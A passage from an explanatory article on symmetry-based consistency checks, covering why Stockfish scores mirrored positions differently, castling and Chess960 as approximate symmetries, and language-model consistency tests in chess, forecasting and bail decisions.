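A test at only one depth could have given either result, since Stockfish failed at depth 10 and passed at depth 15. It also showed a large gap at depth 20 after passing at eight depths in a row.

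Martin and colleagues also searched 200 real-game positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit. The failures eventually stopped in every position. They concluded that every position has a depth beyond which the check no longer fails. But in the Carlsen position, stopping the search at depth 19 would have wrongly suggested that the scores had settled. The experiment shows that gaps usually disappear with enough search, but searches limited to 15 minutes can't prove that the gaps never return.

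### How a reflection reorders the moves

Stockfish lists a piece's moves in order of destination square, counting along each rank in turn from a1. The next table shows this order for a white knight on b1 that can move to d2, a3 or c3.

| Version | Knight on | Order of moves | Same moves on the original board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | b1 | d2, a3, c3 | d2, a3, c3 |
| Left-right reflection | g1 | e2, f3, h3 | d2, c3, a3 |
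| Colour swap | b8 | a6, c6, d7 | a3, c3, d2 |

The reflection reverses the order of the squares within each rank, and the colour swap reverses the order of the ranks, so the three versions have the same choices in three different orders.

Stockfish doesn't search the moves in exactly this order. It starts with the best move from an earlier search, if it has one, and ranks the others by signs of promise, such as what a capture wins or how well a quiet move has worked elsewhere in the search. But the original order can matter when moves tie. ViperMate's *The surprising effects of the “default” move ordering* (2023), a post in the development journal of another chess engine, reports that the accidental order of tied moves can significantly change what the engine skips. Stockfish also sorts only the quiet moves that score above a certain limit and leaves the rest in no specified order.

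Ties in move ranking are most common at the start, when the engine has little information about the position. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then depth 2 and so on, and uses the results of each search to rank the moves for the next. An early difference in order can therefore affect every later search.

### When the order changes the score

Searching moves in a different order doesn't by itself change the result of plain alpha-beta search. Suppose White has three moves, and Black has two replies to each. All scores are from White's point of view.

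| White's move | Score before Black replies | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.0 | -0.3 | 0.4 | -0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the engine searches A, B and C in that order, it first finds that A is worth 0.2. Black's first reply to B leads to -0.3, so B can't be better than A, and the engine skips the other reply. It then finds that C is worth 0.6. If it searches C first, then B and A, it starts with the 0.6 and can skip Black's second reply to both B and A. The first search takes five evaluations and the second takes four, but both return 0.6.

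Stockfish also uses late move reductions, which save time by searching moves later in the move list less deeply. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, an engine typically searches the first three or four moves to full depth and many of the others to a smaller depth. If a reduced search gives a surprisingly good score, the engine searches that move again more deeply.

Now suppose the engine always examines Black's replies to the first two moves. It first scores the third move without considering Black's replies, and examines them only if that score beats the best one so far.

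- In the order A, B, C, the best score after two moves is 0.2. C scores only 0.1 before Black replies, so the engine dismisses it and returns 0.2.
- In the order C, B, A, the engine examines C fully and finds 0.6. A scores 0.3 before Black replies, which is not enough, so the engine returns 0.6.

If the first move order comes from a position and the second from its reflection, the engine's scores for the two differ by 0.4, even though it gives every pair of corresponding positions the same static evaluation. In one version, it misses White's best move because that move is late in the list and looks poor at first.

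Real engines reduce moves more gradually. The engine Weiss reduces the depth for a quiet move by

1.35 + ln(depth) · ln(move number) / 2.75.

At depth 10, this is about 2.5 for the fourth move and 3.9 for the twentieth. Stockfish also reduces later moves more.

Stored results can have a similar effect. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so an engine keeps a table of positions it has searched and reuses the results instead of searching again. UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) give the example of White advancing the d-pawn and c-pawn in either order, with the same black knight move in between.

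Suppose a position scores 0.1 after a short search and 0.6 after a longer one, and two lines lead to it. Line A requires only the short search, while line B requires the longer one. If the engine examines B first, it stores 0.6 and can reuse this better estimate in A. If it examines A first, it runs only the short search and scores A at 0.1.

Richardson, in *Best move changes with hash table size*, asked other programmers why the size of the hash table should affect an engine's choice of move. H. G. Muller replied that an engine could avoid the problem by reusing only results from exactly the required depth, but that this would make it play considerably worse. Hyatt gave an example from a well-known pawn endgame. At depth 18, his program scored the position at 3.17 pawns with a 64K table but at 1.06 with a 128K table, and it chose different moves. The smaller table happened to produce the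 move that deeper searches preferred.

Hyatt's two searches started from the same position in the same orientation. Their outcomes differed because the program had overwritten different results when its transposition table filled up. A symmetry check can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with symmetry.

### Giving both versions the same order

To test whether move order caused the gaps, Martin and colleagues made two modified versions of Stockfish. The first sorted the legal moves by the numbers that represent them. The second converted each move back to the original board before sorting. If the first version started with c3–c4, the second started with the matching move f3–f4 on the reflected board. They ran the first version on each original position and the second on its transformed copy, and counted how often a difference in score disappeared completely.

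| Positions | Depth | Colour-swap differences removed | Axis-reflection differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Lichess, no castling | 10 | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Lichess, no castling | 20 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

This is strong evidence that move order caused most of the gaps at depth 10. It also supports the earlier inference, drawn from Fluri and colleagues' results, that Stockfish's colour-swap gaps come from search rather than its network.

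At depth 20, matching the order rarely made the scores identical. Martin and colleagues therefore also counted a difference as explained if less than 0.4 pawns remained, which raised the share explained to around 50% for both sets of positions. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many differences were small even before matching. In the Lichess positions at depth 20, the median was only 0.06 pawns.

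The experiment changed the order of the program's move list, but other parts of the search can also depend on the board's orientation. A position and its reflection are stored in different places in the engine's table of results, so the engine may overwrite a useful result in one search and keep its counterpart in the other. This should matter more at depth 20, because the engine has far more results to store. Code that checks squares in a fixed order, like the capture calculation that caused the problem in Romstad's program, could also contribute. Martin and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

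The largest gaps arose when Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version of a position but not in the other. This happened in just over 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions. Stockfish scored checkmates so highly that each gap was at least 100 pawns. On random positions, these gaps added at least 3 pawns to the average, which was 3.66 pawns at depth 20. The median gap was 0, so at least half the pairs had identical scores.

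Matching the move order reduced these huge gaps to less than 0.4 in about 45% of the random cases and 60% of the Lichess cases. About 2% of all random positions and 0.2% of all Lichess positions still had large gaps that Martin and colleagues couldn't explain. In a sample of these, one side usually had an overwhelming advantage. Missing a checkmate may not matter much in such positions, because the engine is winning anyway.

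### A wrong score without a bug

Martin and colleagues call the differences a feature, not a bug. As its developers intended, Stockfish spends less time on moves that look unpromising, so it sometimes dismisses a good one. But even if move order explains why the Carlsen position received scores of both 0.66 and 2.17, at least one of those scores is wrong.

Both statements can be true because developers design Stockfish to win games, not to give consistent scores at every depth. Stockfish's announcement of version 15 reports that the new version was 36 rating points stronger than version 14 and won nine times as many game pairs as it lost. The project also judges small changes by game results. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1847* (2025) records a change to the search that scored 8,358 wins, 8,050 losses and 15,240 draws in its first test, a gain of about 3 rating points, and then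 passed a longer test of 177,720 games. Neither test checked whether equivalent positions had similar scores.

Late move reductions make an engine stronger because they save time for searching promising moves more deeply. This benefit can outweigh the occasional good move that the engine misses. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search Instability* quotes Bruce Moreland, who describes contradictory results as a consequence of trying to write a strong program instead of a perfect one. Even in a single position, an engine can first find that a score is at least 25 and then, when it searches again for the exact score, find that it is below 25.

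Developers could make Stockfish list the moves in the same order for every version of a position. Martin and colleagues argue that this would slow the engine without improving its play, though they report no matches that test the claim. Their results suggest that it would remove few of the score gaps at depth 20. Even where it made the scores equal, they could still be wrong. In the example with three moves, an engine that always used the order A, B, C would score both versions at 0.2 and miss the better move in both.

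Martin and colleagues also conclude that symmetry checks are not yet an effective way to find real faults in Stockfish. That is reasonable for a developer looking for bugs, since most failures at depth 10 come from deliberate shortcuts. But for a player who relies on a single score, the gap in the Carlsen position is a useful warning that the evaluation at depth 20 is unreliable, whether or not the code contains a bug.

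## What a failed check shows when a symmetry is only approximate

The gap in the Carlsen position proves an error because the colour swap is always exact. If a tester instead reflects a position left to right and overlooks a castling right, a strong engine can fail the check by correctly evaluating the two positions differently.

### How much error an inexact check can prove

Suppose White can castle in a position but not in its left-right reflection, and the correct evaluations are 0.30 and 0.20. If an engine returns exactly these numbers, a tester who assumes that reflection doesn't change the evaluation would see the gap of 0.10 and conclude that at least one number is off by 0.05 or more. Training the engine to give both positions 0.25 would introduce an error of 0.05 in each evaluation.

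To allow for a true difference, let v and w be the correct evaluations of the two positions, and a and b the engine's. Then

(a − b) − (v − w) = (a − v) − (b − w).

The right-hand side contains the engine's two errors. If the tester knows that v and w differ by at most D, the larger error must be at least

(|a − b| − D) / 2.

For an exact symmetry, D is zero and the result is half the gap, as before. For an approximate symmetry, a gap proves an error only when it is larger than D.

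D is hard to find. In the rook endgame where castling wins a rook, the values differ by 1, so no limit below 1 holds for every position. A tester who assumes a smaller D is relying on evidence about how much castling usually matters.

### What castling is worth at the start of the game

If a program reflects the ordinary starting position and deletes the castling rights, it produces a mirror image of chess without castling. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on that game, and separately on ordinary chess. Each version then played against itself:

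| | Ordinary chess | No castling |
|---|---|---|
| White's score, 1 second per move (10,000 games) | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| White's score, 1 minute per move (1,000 games) | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| Estimated value of a rook, in pawns | 5.63 | 5.02 |

On the scale from -1 to 1, White's advantage rose from 0.036 to 0.066 in the fast games and from 0.016 to 0.026 in the slow ones. The true difference between the two starting positions is therefore about 0.01 to 0.03 for players like AlphaZero. The increase in the fast games is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in the slow games easily could be. Both differences are below 0.05, the smallest threshold in Fluri and colleagues' results, so a tester who wrongly reflected the starting position might never notice the mistake.

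The difference may be zero under perfect play. Longer thinking time led to more draws both with and without castling, which suggests that the starting position is a draw in either game.

AlphaZero's play changed more than the scores did. In ordinary chess it strongly favoured answering 1.e4 with the Berlin Defence, in which White's main fourth move is to castle. Without castling it had no such favourite, and the number of plausible opening lines after 1.e4, as Tomašev and colleagues measured it from the network, rose about fortyfold.

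The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, found games without castling sharper, because both kings take longer to reach safety and attacks count for more. Players have to walk the king to safety one square at a time. The opening move 1.f4, normally doubtful, becomes reasonable because it makes room for the king to go to f2 and then g1. A tester who compared best moves instead of evaluations would therefore see many more justified disagreements.

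The small average also hides differences between openings. Removing castling made the Chigorin Defence harder for Black, but it didn't make the Dutch Defence any better for White. Both players lose the right to castle in these games, so much of the effect probably cancels out. If only White can still castle, only White loses that right in the reflection, and the true difference is likely to be larger.

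### Mirror pairs in Chess960

Chess960 offers another way to measure the effect of castling. Its 960 starting positions shuffle the pieces behind the pawns, always keeping the king between the rooks. Reflecting a position left to right always moves the king to a different file, so the positions form 480 mirror pairs, which the blog post *Chess960 Twins* (2009) calls twins. In both twins, the pieces can develop in the same ways, mirrored, until castling becomes possible.

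Castling always puts the king on the c-file or the g-file, as PlayStrategy's rules explain, but a reflection maps the c-file to the f-file and the g-file to the b-file. Castling in one twin therefore doesn't mirror castling in the other. Both twins start with full castling rights, so comparing them measures the effect of where the king lands. Measuring the effect of losing the right to castle requires a comparison with no-castling chess.

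One pair appears in a list of Stockfish 17's evaluations at depth 20. Panagakos (2026), in *I Analyzed All 960 Freestyle chess Starting Positions with Stockfish 17*, gives the five starting positions that most favour White, including number 783 at +0.83 pawns and number 176 at +0.82. The formula in *Patterns in 960 starting positions I*, a Lichess blog post, converts these numbers into arrangements of pieces:

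| Number | Pieces from file a to file h | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 783 | Queen, rook, king, knight, rook, knight, bishop, bishop | +0.83 |
| 176 | Bishop, bishop, knight, rook, knight, king, rook, queen | +0.82 |

The second row is the first in reverse. Five positions form ten pairs, and each has a 1 in 959 chance of being twins, so if twins' evaluations were unrelated, the five would include a pair of twins only about 1% of the time. Twins therefore probably tend to have similar evaluations.

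However, Stockfish 17 is badly suited to measuring the difference. Its network gives both twins the same static evaluation, so their scores can differ only if castling matters in the moves the search examines. Panagakos also ran Leela, whose network does receive castling rights, but reported only that its general trends were similar.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, evaluated all 960 positions with Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30. The average was +0.33 pawns, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Barthelemy didn't compare twins, but these figures limit the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them to 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 pawns. It would be that large only if one twin were always as far above the average as the other was below it. If twins were no more alike than two randomly chosen positions, it would be about 0.17.

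Some of that spread comes from the search. At depth 10, Stockfish gave position 702 an evaluation of +5.89 pawns, but at depth 30 no position scored above +0.81. Position 333, which had that top score, fell to about +0.5 at depth 40. A difference of a few tenths of a pawn between twins could therefore disappear with a deeper search.

Older data would make it possible to compare all 480 pairs. *A Stockfish Experiment* (2019) compares Stockfish 9's evaluations of all 960 positions, at depth 39 or 40, with the results of engine matches from the rating list CCRL. Stockfish 9 had no neural network.

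Match results from the same rating list suggest that some twins differ much more. According to *Initial Pawn Moves and Castling* (2012), White scored 43.3% from one starting position and 59.8% from its twin. That is a difference of 0.33 on the scale from -1 to 1, about eleven times the difference that removing castling made in AlphaZero's fast games.

The blog raises the possibility that this difference is a fluke. The pair is one of the five with the largest differences, so chance may have played a large part. If each position had about 100 games and a third of them were draws, chance alone would produce about two differences of this size among 480 pairs.

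In four of the five pairs, the players could castle on the first move in one twin. This requires the king and a rook to start on each other's destination squares, with the king on the d-file and a rook on the c-file, or the king on the f-file and a rook on the g-file. This is true of one twin in 162 of the 480 pairs. If castling had nothing to do with the large differences, at least four of the five pairs would include such a position about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence that early castling matters.

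### A language-model test with missing castling rights

Most of Hu and colleagues' left-right copies and nearly half of their half-turn copies had lost castling rights. To limit the effect, they kept only pairs whose Stockfish scores at depth 10 differed by no more than 80 centipawns.

This filter removes pairs where the lost right obviously decides the game. It also supplies a value for D. Hu and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if a model's two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns. If the true difference is at most 80, at least one of those scores must be wrong by more than

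(300 − 80) / 2 = 110 centipawns.

For an exact pair, the figure is 150. But the limit of 80 is only as reliable as Stockfish's search, because the network can't detect a lost castling right. The filter detects the loss only if a search to depth 10 finds a use for the right, so it can miss the loss of one that would bring the king to safety much later.

The filter also discards some pairs that the rules guarantee to be equal, because Stockfish scores them differently at depth 10. The remaining positions are therefore easier for Stockfish to score consistently, and may be easier for models too.

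A more basic problem is that a consistency check is supposed to work without a trusted evaluator, and this one needs Stockfish. That matters little for language models that evaluate chess far less accurately than Stockfish, but a stronger engine might fail the check because it correctly evaluated the lost right as valuable.

Hu and colleagues could have avoided the problem by deleting castling rights from both positions in each pair, as Crafty's symmetry test does, or by using only positions without castling rights. They generated 5,000 left-right pairs and tested the first 500, of which 151 had no castling rights. At that rate, the full set would contain about 1,500 pairs for which the symmetry is exact.

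The table shows the share of all 500 pairs in which each model gave two ordinary scores within 300 centipawns of each other. In the first test, the models received the same position twice, once in chess notation and once in words.

| Model | Notation and words | Colour swap | Left-right reflection | Half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.4% | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% |
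| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88.2% | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.8% | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.2% | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% |

Lost castling rights probably explain few of the failures under reflection. The colour swap keeps all castling rights, yet five of the six models did about equally well on both tests, and Kimi K2 Turbo did better under reflection.

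The half-turn results also need careful interpretation, because the pawnless positions were unusual even before the rotation. But that alone can't explain why the models refused to score positions 1,367 times after the half-turn, compared with 355 times before it.

One colour-swap pair shows both a clear failure and an uninformative pass. Stockfish scored the original at -447 centipawns from White's side and the swapped version at +425. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave -450 both times, nearly matching Stockfish on the original but failing to change the sign after the swap. DeepSeek Chat passed with -150 and +150, but both scores were about 300 centipawns away from Stockfish's.

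The six models date from late 2025, and five of them answered without step-by-step reasoning. Hu and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026 and recalculated the results, but they didn't add newer models. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on models released in 2026, so the percentages may not describe current models.

### How to judge a violation

When a check fails, a tester can find out what the gap means in four steps.

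The first step is to prove that the symmetry applies to this state. In chess, that depends on the transformation and on whether any castling rights or pawns remain.

If castling rights are the only obstacle, a third evaluation can separate a justified difference from an error. Suppose an engine gives 0.30 to a position with castling rights and 0.20 to its left-right reflection without them. The tester deletes the rights from the original position and evaluates it again. If the result is 0.22, the gap of 0.10 has two parts:

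| Comparison | Difference | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Original with and without castling rights | 0.08 | The engine's estimate of what the rights are worth, which may be correct |
| Original without castling rights and its reflection | 0.02 | A true inconsistency, since these two states have equal values |

Only the 0.02 proves an error, of at least 0.01.

**2. The transformation should cover the whole state.** The tester should compare the castling rights, en passant square, move counter and position history before and after the transformation, because software can change or drop them without warning. The tester must also know which side the scores refer to, because that determines whether a colour swap should change their sign.

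**3. Measuring the effect of search.** If the engine makes random choices, analysing the same position several times shows how much its evaluation varies anyway. Comparing the static evaluations of the original and transformed positions shows whether the network itself is inconsistent. If they agree, the gap comes from search, for example because the engine considered the moves in a different order. A gap that disappears at greater depth was still an error at the original depth, but a user who always searches deeper may not need to worry about it.

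To find out which evaluation is wrong, the tester can look up the exact value in a tablebase if the position has seven pieces or fewer and no castling rights. Otherwise the tester needs a much deeper search, preferably repeated with a different engine.

A shallow search can make a correct evaluation look wrong. In one of Hu and colleagues' test positions, Black had only one legal move. Stockfish scored the position at -637 centipawns from White's side at depth 12. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat both gave scores meaning that Black could force checkmate, which looked like a mistake. At depth 18, Stockfish found that Black could force mate in eight moves.

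### Fields without written rules

Some consistency rules are certain even outside games. Fluri and colleagues asked language models for the probability that women would hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and separately for the probability that they would not. The two answers must add up to 1. They tested 175 pairs of questions like this on two models from 2023 or earlier, and the total was off by more than 0.2 for 52.6% of pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% with GPT-4.

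Other rules depend on a judgement about whether two questions mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues also reworded questions and expected the same forecast. One question asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% "by 2035", and its rewording says "before 2035". If "by 2035" includes the year itself, the questions differ slightly, and a careful forecaster could give slightly different answers, just as a chess engine could evaluate two otherwise matching positions differently if one lacks a castling right.

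The formula for approximate symmetries applies here too. If the extra year could add at most 0.05 to the probability, a gap of 0.25 between the forecasts would prove that at least one was off by 0.10 or more. In chess, the tester can avoid estimating such a limit by deleting the castling rights, which makes the pair exact. For questions in ordinary language, a person has to estimate the limit because no rules specify which words can change without changing the answer.

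Whether a rule should hold can also depend on what the model is supposed to do. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with their criminal records made better or worse. In 78 cases the model denied bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record. If bail is a question of fairness, most people would call this an error. If the model is meant to predict who will reoffend, the rule is an empirical claim that a worse record never means a lower risk, and that could be false for some kinds of record.

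The other steps for judging a violation carry over to varying degrees:

- **Checking the transformation.** People can read both versions of a question and look for lost details. Fluri and colleagues did this for their reworded questions, but accept that they may have missed some faulty pairs.
- **Measuring random variation.** A tester can ask the same question several times. When Fluri and colleagues did so, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large differences between reworded questions.
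- **Settling the answer.** Time eventually settles most forecasts. But if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can learn whether that person would have reoffended on release.

Unlike an evaluation of a board position, a published forecast can also change the event it predicts, so two forecasts that look inconsistent may both be reasonable if people would act on them differently.

Approximate checks can still help find cases worth examining. Fluri and colleagues expect violations of certain rules to become rarer as models improve, so testers may have to use looser rules and ask people or trusted models to review what they find. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't change the model.

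Training a model to pass approximate checks is riskier. If the rule is wrong for some inputs, training can replace correct answers with wrong ones and remove the gap that could have revealed the mistake. And a model that learns to satisfy one check may do no better on others. Fluri and colleagues tested this with prompts instead of training, by telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. The share of large violations changed as follows:

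| Check | Original prompt | Prompt to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Fluri and colleagues treat this as only a small piece of evidence. The number of questions was small, and training might have different effects from prompting.

The best counterargument comes from chess, where Leorik gained strength from a built-in reflection that castling makes inexact. But Leorik's developer could check the gain by playing the new version against the old one. Bail decisions have no such independent measure of success, so a developer who forced a model's answers to agree couldn't reliably tell whether this had removed an error or a justified distinction.
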